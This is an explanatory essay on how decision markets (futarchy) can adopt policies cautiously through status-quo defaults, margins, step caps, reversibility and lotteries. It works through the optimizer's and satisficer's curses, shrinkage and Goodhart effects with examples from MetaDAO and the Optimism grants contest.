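# Cautious adoption rules for decision markets: status-quo defaults, margins, step caps and reversibility

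## How a decision market chooses a policy, and the main ways to make it cautious

A decision market is a set of markets that price an outcome under each available choice, with the prices then used to determine the choice. The idea owes most to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who designed a form of government around it and named it futarchy. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) proposed that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and check it after the fact, while speculators' trades determine which policies become law. No country governs itself this way, but some blockchain-based organisations now use a version of it to make decisions.

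A rule that adopts whatever the prices favor chooses the policies that traders expect to raise the welfare measure most. This can lead to bad policies if the prices are wrong or the measure leaves out something people care about. To reduce that risk, a country can keep the status quo unless the case for change is strong, require a large predicted gain, limit the size of any one change, prefer reversible changes, or choose at random among the good proposals. Each of these safeguards also blocks or delays some policies that would have done good, so whether one is worth using depends on how large the errors are.

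### One proposal, two prices

As a hypothetical example, a country is considering a per-kilometre charge on its main roads. Its parliament has defined a welfare measure that runs from 0 to 100, and statisticians will publish the figure later. (Hanson's candidate measures start from GDP and add factors such as lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness.) An exchange opens two markets in an asset that pays one dollar for each point of welfare. Trades in the pass market stand only if the country adopts the charge, and trades in the fail market stand only if the country rejects it. Otherwise the exchange cancels the trades, which Hanson describes as "called off", and returns everyone's money.

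Suppose the pass market settles at $62.00 and the fail market at $60.50. A trader who buys at $62.00 in the pass market gets the $62.00 back if the country rejects the charge. If the country adopts it and welfare comes out at 65, she makes $3, and if welfare comes out at 58 she loses $4. Rejection costs her nothing, so only the futures in which the charge goes ahead affect what she is willing to pay. Write *p* for the chance of adoption, *W* for welfare and *x* for the price:

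expected profit = *p* × (E[*W* | adopted] − *x*) + (1 − *p*) × 0

For any *p* above zero, this is positive exactly when she expects welfare under the charge to exceed the price. Traders who reason like her push the pass price towards their shared estimate of welfare with the charge, and the fail price towards their estimate without it. The predicted gain is the pass price minus the fail price, here 1.50 points.

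The chance of adoption still affects how hard traders try, because *p* multiplies the profit. Someone who sees merit in a proposal that everyone else has dismissed can earn very little by backing it, and Hanson concedes that the reward might be too small once trading costs are included.

The gap between the prices also compares futures in which the policy is adopted with futures in which it is not, and this differs slightly from the policy's effect. In Hanson's example, a company's board knows more than the traders. Traders may price the stock higher if the board keeps its chief executive, even though their own information favors dismissal, because keeping the executive would suggest that the board knows something good. Hanson recommends that the insiders trade too, or that the prices control the decision directly. In both cases he wants a short, fixed window for the decision, so that traders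 need not worry about what they might learn before a later decision.

### What "clearly" requires

In Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy*, the basic rule is that a proposal becomes law when a betting market "clearly estimates" that it would increase expected national welfare. The market's estimate of E[*W* | *N*] must be higher than its estimate of E[*W* | *Q*], where *W* is national welfare, *N* is the new policy and *Q* is the status quo. Without the word "clearly", a gap of one cent would be enough to change the law.

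Hanson wanted the word there because prices fluctuate for reasons unrelated to policy, such as who happened to trade that afternoon. He was also concerned about thin markets, which have few traders. If a market never forms, the worst result is that the country keeps a status quo it ought to have changed. A thin market with erratic prices is more dangerous because it might accidentally seem to favor a bad proposal. Hanson then argues that a market controlling important policy cannot stay thin, because interested parties on both sides will pay to move the price and speculators will trade against them. That may be right for a national tax, but it is less reassuring for a small organisation deciding on a small grant.

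His paper offers two ways to pin the word down, and both use the bid (the highest price a buyer currently offers) and the ask (the lowest price a seller will accept). In a scheme for companies, the price given dismissal of the chief executive counts as clearly higher if the bid in that market stands above the ask in the other for 90% of the last week of a quarter. For a nation he suggests, in a footnote and only as an illustration, a set of very conservative terms:

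- Anyone may propose a policy for a fee of $100,000, which the proposer gets back ten times over if the policy wins approval.
- The gap between the two prices must be at least twice both bid-ask spreads, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks.
- A second market, which can veto the policy, uses the definition of welfare that will be in force one year later.

Suppose the pass market for the road charge has a bid of $61.80 and an ask of $62.20, a spread of $0.40, while the fail market has a bid of $60.20 and an ask of $60.80, a spread of $0.60. The gap between the midpoints is $1.50, which passes the price test in the first week because it is more than twice the wider spread, or $1.20. If the gap falls to $1.10 in the second week and the spreads don't change, the charge fails, even though traders still expect it to do good. Spreads tend to widen when traders disagree or stay away, which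 raises the hurdle, and in a busy market the hurdle shrinks to almost nothing.

The fee has a separate purpose, which is to account for the public attention that every live proposal takes up. The two prices don't reflect this burden because people bear it whether or not the proposal passes. With the tenfold refund, a proposer with no other stake breaks even at a 10% chance of approval, so the fee deters hopeless proposals far more than plausible ones. The refund doesn't help people who cannot raise the fee in the first place. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this objection early, in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), where he thought the fee would shut a lot of people out. Hanson would probably reply that a market run under the strict rules can approve a laxer set beneath them, with a lower fee.

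### A veto based on next year's definition

A decision market can choose a harmful policy because speculators have bad information or because the definition of welfare contains an oversight. In the first case, Hanson reasons, speculators will trade against the policy as soon as they learn better, and the new prices will provide the authority to repeal it. In the second, traders will keep favoring the policy for as long as the definition rewards it, and representatives may fix the definition too late if the policy is expensive to undo.

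His remedy is the second market, which prices the same proposal against welfare as the law will define it after a set delay. If those prices show a clear predicted loss, the proposal is blocked. Suppose the road charge would send lorries through villages at night, and the welfare measure has no term for noise. Under today's definition, the prices are still $62.00 and $60.50. A trader who spots the omission can bet that parliament will add a noise term within the year. If other traders agree, the second market's prices might settle at $57 with the charge and $59 without it, which would block the charge.

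With *W*₀ for welfare on today's definition and *W*₁ for welfare on the definition a year from now, the full rule reads:

adopt if E[*W*₀ | adopted] is clearly above E[*W*₀ | rejected], unless E[*W*₁ | adopted] is clearly below E[*W*₁ | rejected]

A proposal that passes both tests becomes law at once; the one-year delay only determines which definition the second market uses. Because both tests include the word "clearly", doubt in the first market protects the status quo, while doubt in the second lets the new policy through.

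Hanson admits that the veto would give more power to representatives with private knowledge of coming changes to the definition, but he considers this acceptable. A larger limitation is that the veto catches only omissions that parliament will recognise and repair within the chosen period. It would miss harm that takes ten years to show or that falls on people no majority cares about. A longer delay would catch more, but traders would then have to forecast politics as well as the effects of policy. Hanson would also bar markets from approving policies that substantially change how the country measures welfare, because speculators would otherwise approve a policy that raised only the measured figure.

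### MetaDAO's three percent

The best-documented working case is MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain whose software holds its funds and releases them when market prices favour a proposal. According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO*, the organisation's documentation lists 96 proposals for 14 organisations since November 2023. The welfare measure is the price of the organisation's own token. A trader deposits money and receives two claims on it, one valid only if the proposal passes and the other only if it fails. If the proposal fails, any trades she made with the pass claim are void and she redeems the fail claim in full, provided she hasn't traded it, so the effect is the same as a called-off trade.

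Delphi Digital, a research firm, illustrates the rule with a token that trades at $1,000 on the ordinary market, $1,100 in the pass market and $900 in the fail market. Trading lasts three days, and the software takes a time-weighted average of each price. The proposal passes if the average pass price is at least 3% above the average fail price, so with an average fail price of $900, the average pass price must be at least $927. Averaging reduces the effect of a last-minute push on the price, but Delphi Digital points out that it also gives the quiet first day as much weight as the last, when most people trade, so someone could lock in favorable prices early. MetaDAO's software seems to address this at least partly. An independent developer guide, *MetaDAO*, which its writer checked against the live programs in May 2026, reports that averaging begins only after the first 24 hours and that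 the software limits how far the recorded price can move at each update.

The 3% threshold appears to be the usual setting rather than a fixed rule. Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy* and Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* also give 3%, but Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* lists the threshold among the settings that each organisation chooses for itself. MetaDAO's own disclosure filing, Blockworks' *MetaDAO*, describes the decision markets without stating a threshold. According to the filing, the markets are not the only control on proposals, because a group of key-holders directed by MetaDAO's service company can remove or cancel proposals when they cannot otherwise execute.

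The developer guide reports one exception, a threshold of minus 3% for proposals that the organisation's team sponsors. With a fail price of $900, a team proposal would pass at $873, so it can pass even when traders expect it to lose money. If the guide is right, the rule favours the status quo in close cases when an outsider makes the proposal, but favours the change when the team does.

Hanson disliked a fixed percentage margin. He advises MetaDAO, which pays him in tokens. *Meeting with Robin Hanson*, a set of notes taken for MetaDAO when the margin under discussion was 5%, records his view that the margin should depend on how noisy the prices are. He wanted MetaDAO to set the percentage by fitting a statistical model to the price data. He objected that a fixed percentage would reject a proposal certain to earn the organisation $100, which it ought to accept. In the notes' example, there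 are one million tokens and the fail price is $8, so the organisation is worth $8 million. A 5% margin would then reject every proposal worth less than $400,000, and a 3% margin every proposal worth less than $240,000, however sure the traders are.

The same 3% is probably too low in the smallest markets, where one large trader can flip the result. The developer guide warns that newer organisations may have under $10,000 in each market, and a $1,000 trade in a market that small can move its own price by 10% or more.

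### Four problems and the devices that answer them

Noisy prices are the problem Hanson had in mind with "clearly". Three others come up throughout the debate over cautious rules.

A rule that picks the best-looking proposal tends to pick an overestimated one, even if the market's errors average zero. If twenty worthless proposals are each slightly mispriced, some will look good by luck, and the rule will pick the one whose value was most overestimated.

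Unmeasured values are things people care about that the welfare measure leaves out. Hanson notes that speculators will favor any policy that raises measured welfare, whether it does so by raising real welfare or by increasing the error in the measure. He thinks this problem is manageable because companies already use imperfect measures to pay their managers, and he would include every substantial factor in the measure, however rough the data. But this only helps with omissions that somebody has already noticed. The problem is milder for an organisation with a narrow goal than for a country, whose objectives are more complex. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024), a study of how blockchain organisations govern themselves, describes market-based voting as well suited to MetaDAO because MetaDAO's main objective is to maximise token value.

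Manipulation means trying to move a price to get a particular decision. Hanson argues that interested parties can add noise to prices but cannot bias them on average, because other traders will correct any bias they can predict. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* disputes this for token markets, with worked examples in which a proposer profits by holding the pass price above a 2% hurdle.

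A designer can use five main devices against these problems. Under a status-quo default, nothing changes unless a proposal meets the adoption test, so a tied or missing market counts as a rejection. The margin is the smallest predicted gain at which a proposal passes. With a margin *m*, the country adopts the road charge only if the pass price exceeds the fail price by at least *m*.

A step cap limits how far one policy may move the system from a baseline, which is the state or course of events used to measure the change. Hanson's national design has no such cap. He left the pace of reform to speculators, who should take the harm from disruption into account when they trade. But his central bank example does have one. Each week, three markets price how the economy would do with interest rates one unit higher, one unit lower or unchanged, so rates can't move more than one unit a week, whatever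 traders believe.

A preference for reversibility sets a lower threshold for policies the country can undo. It might require a predicted gain of 1.2 points for a road charge that parliament can repeal next year, but 3 points for the permanent sale of the roads. A lottery picks at random among the proposals that pass the test, whereas an ordinary decision market picks the one with the highest predicted gain. The quantilizer, a design from AI safety, similarly picks at random from the top fraction of its options.

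In AI safety, the general aim behind such designs is called mild optimization, which means building systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. This restraint is needed because a system that searches very hard for the highest score on an imperfect measure is likely to find the cases where the measure is wrong, which is also a problem for decision markets.

| Device | Problem it is mainly for | How it is supposed to help |
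|---|---|---|
| Status-quo default | Noisy prices | An absent or undecided market changes nothing |
| Margin | Noisy prices; overestimates | Small gains, which may be pure error, do not count |
| Price averaging | Manipulation; noisy prices | A brief push on the price has little effect |
| Delayed veto | Unmeasured values | Traders can bet on a coming repair to the measure |
| Step cap | Unmeasured values; overestimates | One mistake can do only so much damage |
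| Preference for reversibility | Unmeasured values; overestimates | The country can undo what turns out badly |
| Lottery | Overestimates; manipulation | The top price no longer guarantees the win |

The devices can interfere with each other. Suppose a step cap lets the country introduce only a third of the road charge at a time, and the predicted gain shrinks in proportion, from 1.50 to 0.50. The margin of 1.20 from the earlier example would then reject every instalment, even though the whole policy would have passed. Hanson noted that small decisions rarely change national welfare enough for a market to detect. He advised bundling them, for example by proposing a rule for all stadiums rather than for a single one, but a step cap might well forbid such a bundle.

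## Why the policy that looks best tends to disappoint

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the tendency to pick overestimated options and showed that the resulting disappointment can be large. Whether this justifies a margin depends on how good the average proposal is, which we can't infer from the curse alone.

### Three options worth nothing

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options each have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst expects an average gain of 0.85 when the true gain is zero.

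The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30 worthless options, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the best option then often wins on merit. But they reduce it more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced figures that had come from a faulty simulation. All amounts below are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

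| Gap between the options' true values | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a disappointing result doesn't imply a bad decision. The mistake is to treat the winning estimate as a forecast of what the choice will bring. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But a treasury that had already spent the predicted gain would be in trouble if the policy fell short.

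Unequal noise is different because the option with the highest estimate may no longer be the best choice. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, and its label is exact. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest reads 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. For the same reason, a large predicted gain in a market with a handful of traders may deserve less weight than a modest one in a busy market.

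### One proposal against a threshold

Many decision markets judge one proposal at a time instead of choosing the best of several, but the policies they adopt still tend to disappoint. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that overvaluation follows whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Marks considers this the most general of a group of related curses, including the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item.

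Suppose the road charge would actually change nothing, and price noise gives the predicted gain a standard deviation of one point. With no margin, the charge passes half the time, and its predicted gain averages 0.80 points when it does. With a margin of one point, it passes only 16% of the time, but its predicted gain then averages 1.53 points. The margin keeps out most of the worthless proposals, but those that pass fall short of their predicted gains by almost twice as much. Anyone who judges a margin by whether adopted policies deliver the gains that prices predicted could therefore easily conclude that it had made things worse.

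### Shrinkage, and the margin it implies

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates before acting on them, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Before seeing the price, the decision maker forms a prior, which is a view of how good such policies usually are, and then combines it with the price using Bayes' rule. The result lies between the two. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the usual range.

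Suppose the true gains of all proposals follow a normal distribution with mean −*a* and variance *T*. A positive *a* means that the average proposal does harm. The predicted gain *g* is the true gain plus price noise that averages zero and has variance *S*. Bayes' rule then gives:

expected true gain, given *g* = (*T* × *g* − *S* × *a*) / (*S* + *T*)

The price gets a weight of *T*/(*S* + *T*) and the prior mean gets the rest, so noisier prices count for less. The expected gain is above zero when *T* × *g* exceeds *S* × *a*, which gives the adoption rule:

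adopt if *g* > *a* × *S* / *T*

The right-hand side is the largest margin that the curse can justify in this model. If the average proposal is neutral, *a* is zero and so is the margin, however noisy the prices are. Shrinkage may then cut a predicted gain to a fifth of its size, but the gain is still positive. The table applies the formula to the road charge, using its predicted gain of 1.50 points and setting *T* to 1.

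| Average proposal | Noise variance *S* | Justified margin | Expected true gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | Adopt |
| Neutral | 4 | 0 | 0.30 | Adopt |
| Loses 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Adopt |
| Loses 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | −0.10 | Reject |
| Gains 0.5 | 4 | −2.0 | 0.70 | Adopt |

The last row has a negative margin. If proposals are usually good and market prices are very noisy, the country should adopt some policies with a small predicted loss, because that loss is more likely to be noise than a sign of a bad policy. By the same reasoning, MetaDAO's threshold of minus 3% for proposals from an organisation's own team would make sense, provided those proposals are good on average.

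MetaDAO's ordinary 3% margin is harder to justify this way. If price noise is as large as the real variation between proposals, a 3% margin is right only if the average proposal would destroy 3% of the organisation's value. If the noise variance is ten times the real variation, which seems possible in the smallest markets, an average loss of 0.3% is enough to justify the margin. The formula supports Hanson's view that the margin should depend on how noisy the prices are. It also supports his objection about the proposal certain to earn $100, since a proposal with no uncertainty has an *S* of zero and needs no margin. But noise only magnifies some other reason for caution, and fitting a model to the price data, as Hanson suggests, would measure the noise without revealing *a*.

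A cost of switching is another such reason. If changing the law costs *c* points that the welfare measure doesn't count, the expected true gain has to exceed *c*, and the rule becomes:

adopt if *g* > *c* + (*a* + *c*) × *S* / *T*

With a neutral prior, a switching cost *c* of 0.2 points and a noise variance four times the real variation, the margin is one point, five times the switching cost. If the measure counts the cost of disruption, as Hanson intends, traders have already subtracted it and *c* should be zero. People can want a margin for reasons outside this calculation, such as harm to things the measure omits or a preference for acting on a pessimistic estimate.

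### Traders may already have made the correction

The derivation treats a price as the true value plus noise, but traders have a reason to make prices more accurate than that. Trades in the pass market stand only if the policy is adopted, which is most likely when the pass price is too high. A careless buyer's trades therefore tend to go through when she has overpaid, much as the winner of an auction tends to overpay. An experienced buyer bids less to allow for this, and if adopted policies kept falling short of their pass prices, traders could profit by selling.

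If enough of them do so, there is no curse left to correct. Smith and Winkler's argument depends on the difference between two ways an estimate can be unbiased. In the first, the errors average zero for a policy with a given true gain. In the second, the true gains average 1.50 among all the policies with a predicted gain of 1.50. Only an estimate that lacks the second property suffers from the curse. A price that has it already matches what Bayes' rule would give, including whatever is known about how proposals usually turn out (the prior). Applying a margin of *aS*/*T* to such a price would count the prior twice and reject policies worth having.

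Ordinary forecasting markets seem to be fairly well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. A decision market needs a stricter kind of accuracy because it depends on a small difference between two prices, and its accuracy is harder to check because only one of the two markets ever gets an outcome to compare with its price. If the fail market's price were consistently too low, every proposal could look good, and a record of adopted policies alone wouldn't reveal the error.

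### What the average proposal is worth

Trials of social and economic programs provide some evidence on the sign of *a*. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) collected results from 36 papers first released in 2026, nearly all of them randomized trials. With outcomes coded so that positive is good, most effects were modest, relatively few were negative, and a small number were very large. On the 21 most recent papers, guessing zero gave a mean squared error of 0.040 (in squared standard deviations of the outcome), and guessing the average of the other papers lowered it only to 0.035. These errors imply an average effect of somewhat under a tenth of a standard deviation, with a good deal of variation around it.

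This is weaker support for a negative margin than it first appears, because researchers run trials on programs they have reason to think will work, and they measure the outcomes those programs are meant to improve. A decision market open to anyone with $100,000 would attract proposals without that vetting. Trials also measure effects on outcomes such as school enrollment without subtracting what the program cost taxpayers, whereas a national welfare measure should reflect both the benefit and the cost. A program with a small benefit and a moderate cost therefore counts as a success in a trial even though the market would count it as a loss.

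*How Do Policymakers Update* notes that programs often do worse when governments expand them after a trial, and that pilots run by charities often have larger and less certain effects. For public works, ENR's *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'* reports average cost overruns from 24% for highways to 85% for dams. Benefits fell short of forecasts by 34% for rail and 58% for bus rapid transit, while the forecasts for roads and bridges were fairly accurate. In about a fifth of the projects, benefits exceeded forecasts by more than enough to make up for the cost overruns.

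Using the average shortfall in figures like these as the margin for new projects can go wrong, as Antler and Bachi (2024) explain in *Naive Calibration*. The past projects with known results are the ones somebody approved, so some of their shortfall is only the satisficer's curse. In a version of their example, an entrepreneur considers projects that each cost 0.40 and are equally likely to earn any amount from 0 to 1. Her estimate is exactly right 60% of the time and is otherwise a random number from the same range. The estimates are unbiased overall, but the approved projects disappoint on average, so she starts deducting their average shortfall from each new estimate. This raises her bar, which changes which projects enter her records and therefore the deduction, until she settles at a deduction of 0.10 and a bar of 0.50.

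The right bar is 0.33, which is below the cost of the project. The average project earns 0.50, so a mediocre estimate may well be a random number attached to a good project. Her caution leads her to reject every worthwhile project with an estimate between 0.33 and 0.50, so her records never show what those projects would have earned. Antler and Bachi suggest that this could help explain why firms demand returns well above their cost of capital. Setting a decision market's margin from the shortfalls of adopted policies could lead to the same error.

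### How far forecasters overestimate

Distinguishing optimism from selection requires forecasts for studies that nobody chose because of those forecasts. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) comes close to providing this. It analyzes the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect predictions of what their studies will find. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger.

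Some of the findings fit poorly with the theory that informed traders correct everyone else. Academics did better than non-academics, but expertise in the study's own field did not help, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. In a thread about the findings, Vivalt explained that overconfident people were worse forecasters throughout, even though a given forecaster did slightly better when more confident. If confident people place larger bets, a market might give them too much influence, at least until they run out of money.

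Vivalt advises policymakers who collect such forecasts to cut the effect sizes by about half. Whether this supports a margin depends on how forecasters overestimate. If they double every effect, a forecast gain is still a gain after halving, and a country facing no other cost should still adopt every policy with a positive forecast. If they add a fixed amount to every effect, say 0.3 points, a policy with a forecast gain of 0.2 is probably harmful, and the margin should be at least 0.3. The advice to halve fits the first pattern better. Even then, a policy whose cost isn't in the forecast would need a predicted benefit of twice that cost.

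AI models appear to need much less correction. Vivalt gave several of them the registered plans of trials that had not yet reported results when the models' training data ended. The best-fit lines relating results to forecasts had slopes of 0.86 for two models and 0.90 for a third, where 1 would mean that the forecasts needed no shrinking. The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, had a mean squared error of 0.021 on the sample where guessing zero gave 0.040. After allowing for sampling error in the trials, the forecasts had less than half the error of guessing the average of the other papers. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) warns that models may still exaggerate effects when they play the part of a trial's participants. If traders rely on direct forecasts as good as these, shrinkage will matter less than it did when people made the predictions alone.

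### The Optimism grants contest

The best evidence from a decision market with many proposals comes from Optimism, an organisation that coordinates a family of linked blockchains called the Superchain. In spring 2025 it ran a contest between a market and its Grants Council, the committee that normally awards its grants. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the market and the council each picked five winners from the same 22 projects, and every winner was to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The goal was to increase total value locked, the dollar value of users' deposits with a project. Traders on a platform named Butter priced how much each project's Superchain deposits would grow over the 84 days from March 20 to June 12 if it got a grant.

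After removing 4,122 suspected bots, Optimism counted 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, all made with play money. Nearly nine in ten forecasters were new to Optimism's governance, and these newcomers began with 50 play tokens each.

| Market rank | Project | Predicted growth in deposits | Council rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool | $59.0 million | 2 |
| 2 | SuperForm | $48.0 million | 3 |
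| 3 | Balancer & Beets | $47.0 million | 6 |
| 4 | Avantis | $44.0 million | Outside the top 10 |
| 5 | Polynomial | $41.2 million | Outside the top 10 |
| 6 | Silo (no grant from the market) | $41.2 million | 8 |

The predictions for the five winners add up to about $239 million in deposit growth. Their deposits grew by about $31 million, according to a reply under *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* from a participant on the council's side. Rocket Pool, the market's favorite, stayed at zero. Optimism thinks people confused deposits in Rocket Pool's own software with deposits of the token it issues, which circulates in other projects.

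The market ranked projects better than the council did. The market's five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's top five, and they included the two best performers of all, but also the worst project that either side selected. Nearly all of the market's lead came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five.

A council member disputed even this in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, pointing out that Balancer & Beets had lost deposits when measured in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. On that account, the dollar gain came mostly from rising token prices, and the grant had attracted little new money. The reply in *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* added that the dollar had lost about 10% against the euro, and that the council had received little more than a list of names, with no plans for how the projects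 would spend the money. It suggested that a random draw from the list would be a fairer comparison. Optimism answered that the council had been free to run its usual application process. Each side picked only three projects that the other didn't, and one project was an outlier, so the contest can't establish which method picks better.

It is more informative about the size of the overestimate. Optimism reports that the market overestimated growth across all the projects. If the curse were the only problem, the errors across all 22 projects would average out to about zero, and the projects that missed out would tend to do better than their prices implied. The market predicted average growth of about $48 million for the five winners, but they grew by an average of about $6 million, a shortfall of $42 million. For the five projects ranked just below them, the average prediction was $39 million.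 Even if the whole $9 million difference was luck, it would explain only about a fifth of the winners' shortfall, and the rest looks like general optimism.

The traders' predictions were well above the projects' own estimates. Play money is a likely cause, since nobody lost anything by pricing a project too high. Optimism also suspects that the 50 million play tokens it used to start the markets anchored the prices, and that some traders were trying to win grants for projects they favored.

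Because the inflation affected so many projects, it probably distorted the ranking less than the predictions. But it would have made a fixed threshold useless. A rule that funded any project with predicted growth above $30 million would have accepted all of the market's top ten, though the winners averaged a fifth of that amount. To screen out weak projects, the margin would have had to cover a bias of tens of millions of dollars, and nobody knew its size until the contest ended.

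Predicted growth with a grant also differs from the growth the grant causes. Optimism's follow-up *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects on either side of the cutoff. The prices of the fifth and sixth projects differed by less than 0.1%, yet only the fifth won a grant, so for projects this close the award was nearly random. The grants at first appeared to raise deposits. Once the analysis allowed for each project's growth since December, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. With 5 funded projects and 17 unfunded ones, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Traders may also have found projects that were going to grow anyway. A fail market for each project, pricing its growth without the grant, would have shown whether traders expected the money to make any difference.

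## When a higher margin selects for unmeasured harm

A trader in the Optimism contest could have forecast Balancer & Beets' growth perfectly even if the grant attracted no new money, because rising token prices counted as growth.

Errors like this differ from the noise and optimism of the last section. The gap between what a market predicts and what a policy is really worth has two parts:

predicted gain − true gain = (predicted gain − measured gain) + (measured gain − true gain)

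The first bracket is price error and the second is measure error. Traders have a financial reason to remove price error but not measure error, because the exchange pays out on the measure. A trader who knows that the road charge will send lorries through villages at night can still profit by buying in the pass market if measured welfare ends up above the price. Shrinkage corrects only for noise in the price, so it doesn't remove measure error either. The market's track record doesn't reveal the problem, because a harmful policy that raises the measure as predicted counts as a success.

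Hanson lists this among the objections to his own design, under the heading "Decisions Would Magnify Measurement Errors". He expects the harm to be greater when policies can easily push the error in a consistent direction. As an example of a bad measure, he cites the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and made a few enormous ones.

Part of Hanson's reply is that other institutions face the same problem. Any government that acts on crude statistics may increase the error in them instead of welfare. That is true, but a minister who reads a study of GDP can also consider harm that GDP leaves out, such as harm from lorries. There is no such check under a rule that adopts whatever the prices favor. In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, Hanson compares his design with one in which later evaluators use their own judgment about things that are hard to measure. He argues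 that the biggest decisions should go to the rule that makes the fewest errors, even if it is slow or costly. No country has tried either design, so nobody knows which makes fewer errors.

### One exploit in a hundred proposals

A margin does not reduce measure error, and it can make the consequences much worse. Suppose a country receives 1,000 proposals and prices are exact. For 990 honest proposals, the measured gain equals the true gain and is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 10 exploit the measure. Their measured gains are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, but each has a true gain of −10.

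| Margin | Proposals adopted | Exploits among them | Average measured gain | Average true gain | Total true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 505 | 2% | 0.84 | 0.58 | 295 |
| 1 | 167 | 6% | 1.61 | 0.85 | 142 |
| 2 | 31 | 27% | 2.62 | −0.99 | −31 |
| 3 | 6 | 79% | 3.69 | −7.20 | −46 |

Raising the margin from 0 to 1 halves the total gain, because it blocks 338 proposals and nearly all of them were worth adopting. The average adopted policy still improves, which might persuade the country that the margin is working. At a margin of 3, the few policies that pass raise measured welfare by an average of 3.69 points but lower true welfare by 7.20, compared with a loss of only 0.1 points per proposal if proposals were chosen at random.

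For a proposal with measured gain *g*, the odds that it is an exploit are:

odds = (1/99) × e^(3*g* − 4.5)

Each extra point of measured gain multiplies the odds that a proposal is an exploit by about 20, and those odds reach even at just over 3 points. If exploits were a hundred times rarer, the odds would reach even only 1.5 points higher.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on exploits having higher measured gains than honest proposals. If both groups had the same measured gains, exploits would stay at 1% of adoptions whatever the margin. But exploits plausibly do have higher measured gains, because it is often easier to design a policy that only raises a statistic than one that also does the good the statistic is supposed to track.

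### Heavy and light tails

The example assumes a particular kind of error, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a more general result. The measured value is *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error, and the result concerns the average *V* among options whose measured value exceeds a threshold. A decision market with a margin selects options by such a threshold when its prices are exact.

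The effect of raising the threshold depends on how often the error takes extreme values. Extreme values become rare quickly under a light-tailed distribution such as the normal. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of large swings in financial returns, falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose a policy has a measured gain of 10. If the true gain and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the most likely explanation is a true gain of 5 and an error of 5. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is an ordinary true gain and a very large error.

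If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and *V* has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than *V*, that average falls back to the average of all the options, so a very high margin would pick policies no better than random ones.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective a chooser can safely be when the error has heavy tails. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the recommended limit is the top 49% of proposals. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, far higher than any plausible measure of national welfare would reach.

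Both threshold results assume that *X* and *V* are independent, so knowing the error doesn't help predict the true value. Exploits violate this assumption because their errors average +13 and their true value is always −10. This is why the example does far worse than random even though its distributions have light tails.

Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice too, and they show that weaker assumptions are not always enough. In their counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only middling policies (with true values between −1 and 1) have any error. As the threshold rises, almost every policy that passes is a middling one with a large error.

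Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out a case without independence. Let *a* be the variance of the true gain, *b* the variance of the error and *c* the covariance between them, with both normal. For a high margin *m*:

average true gain of adopted policies ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

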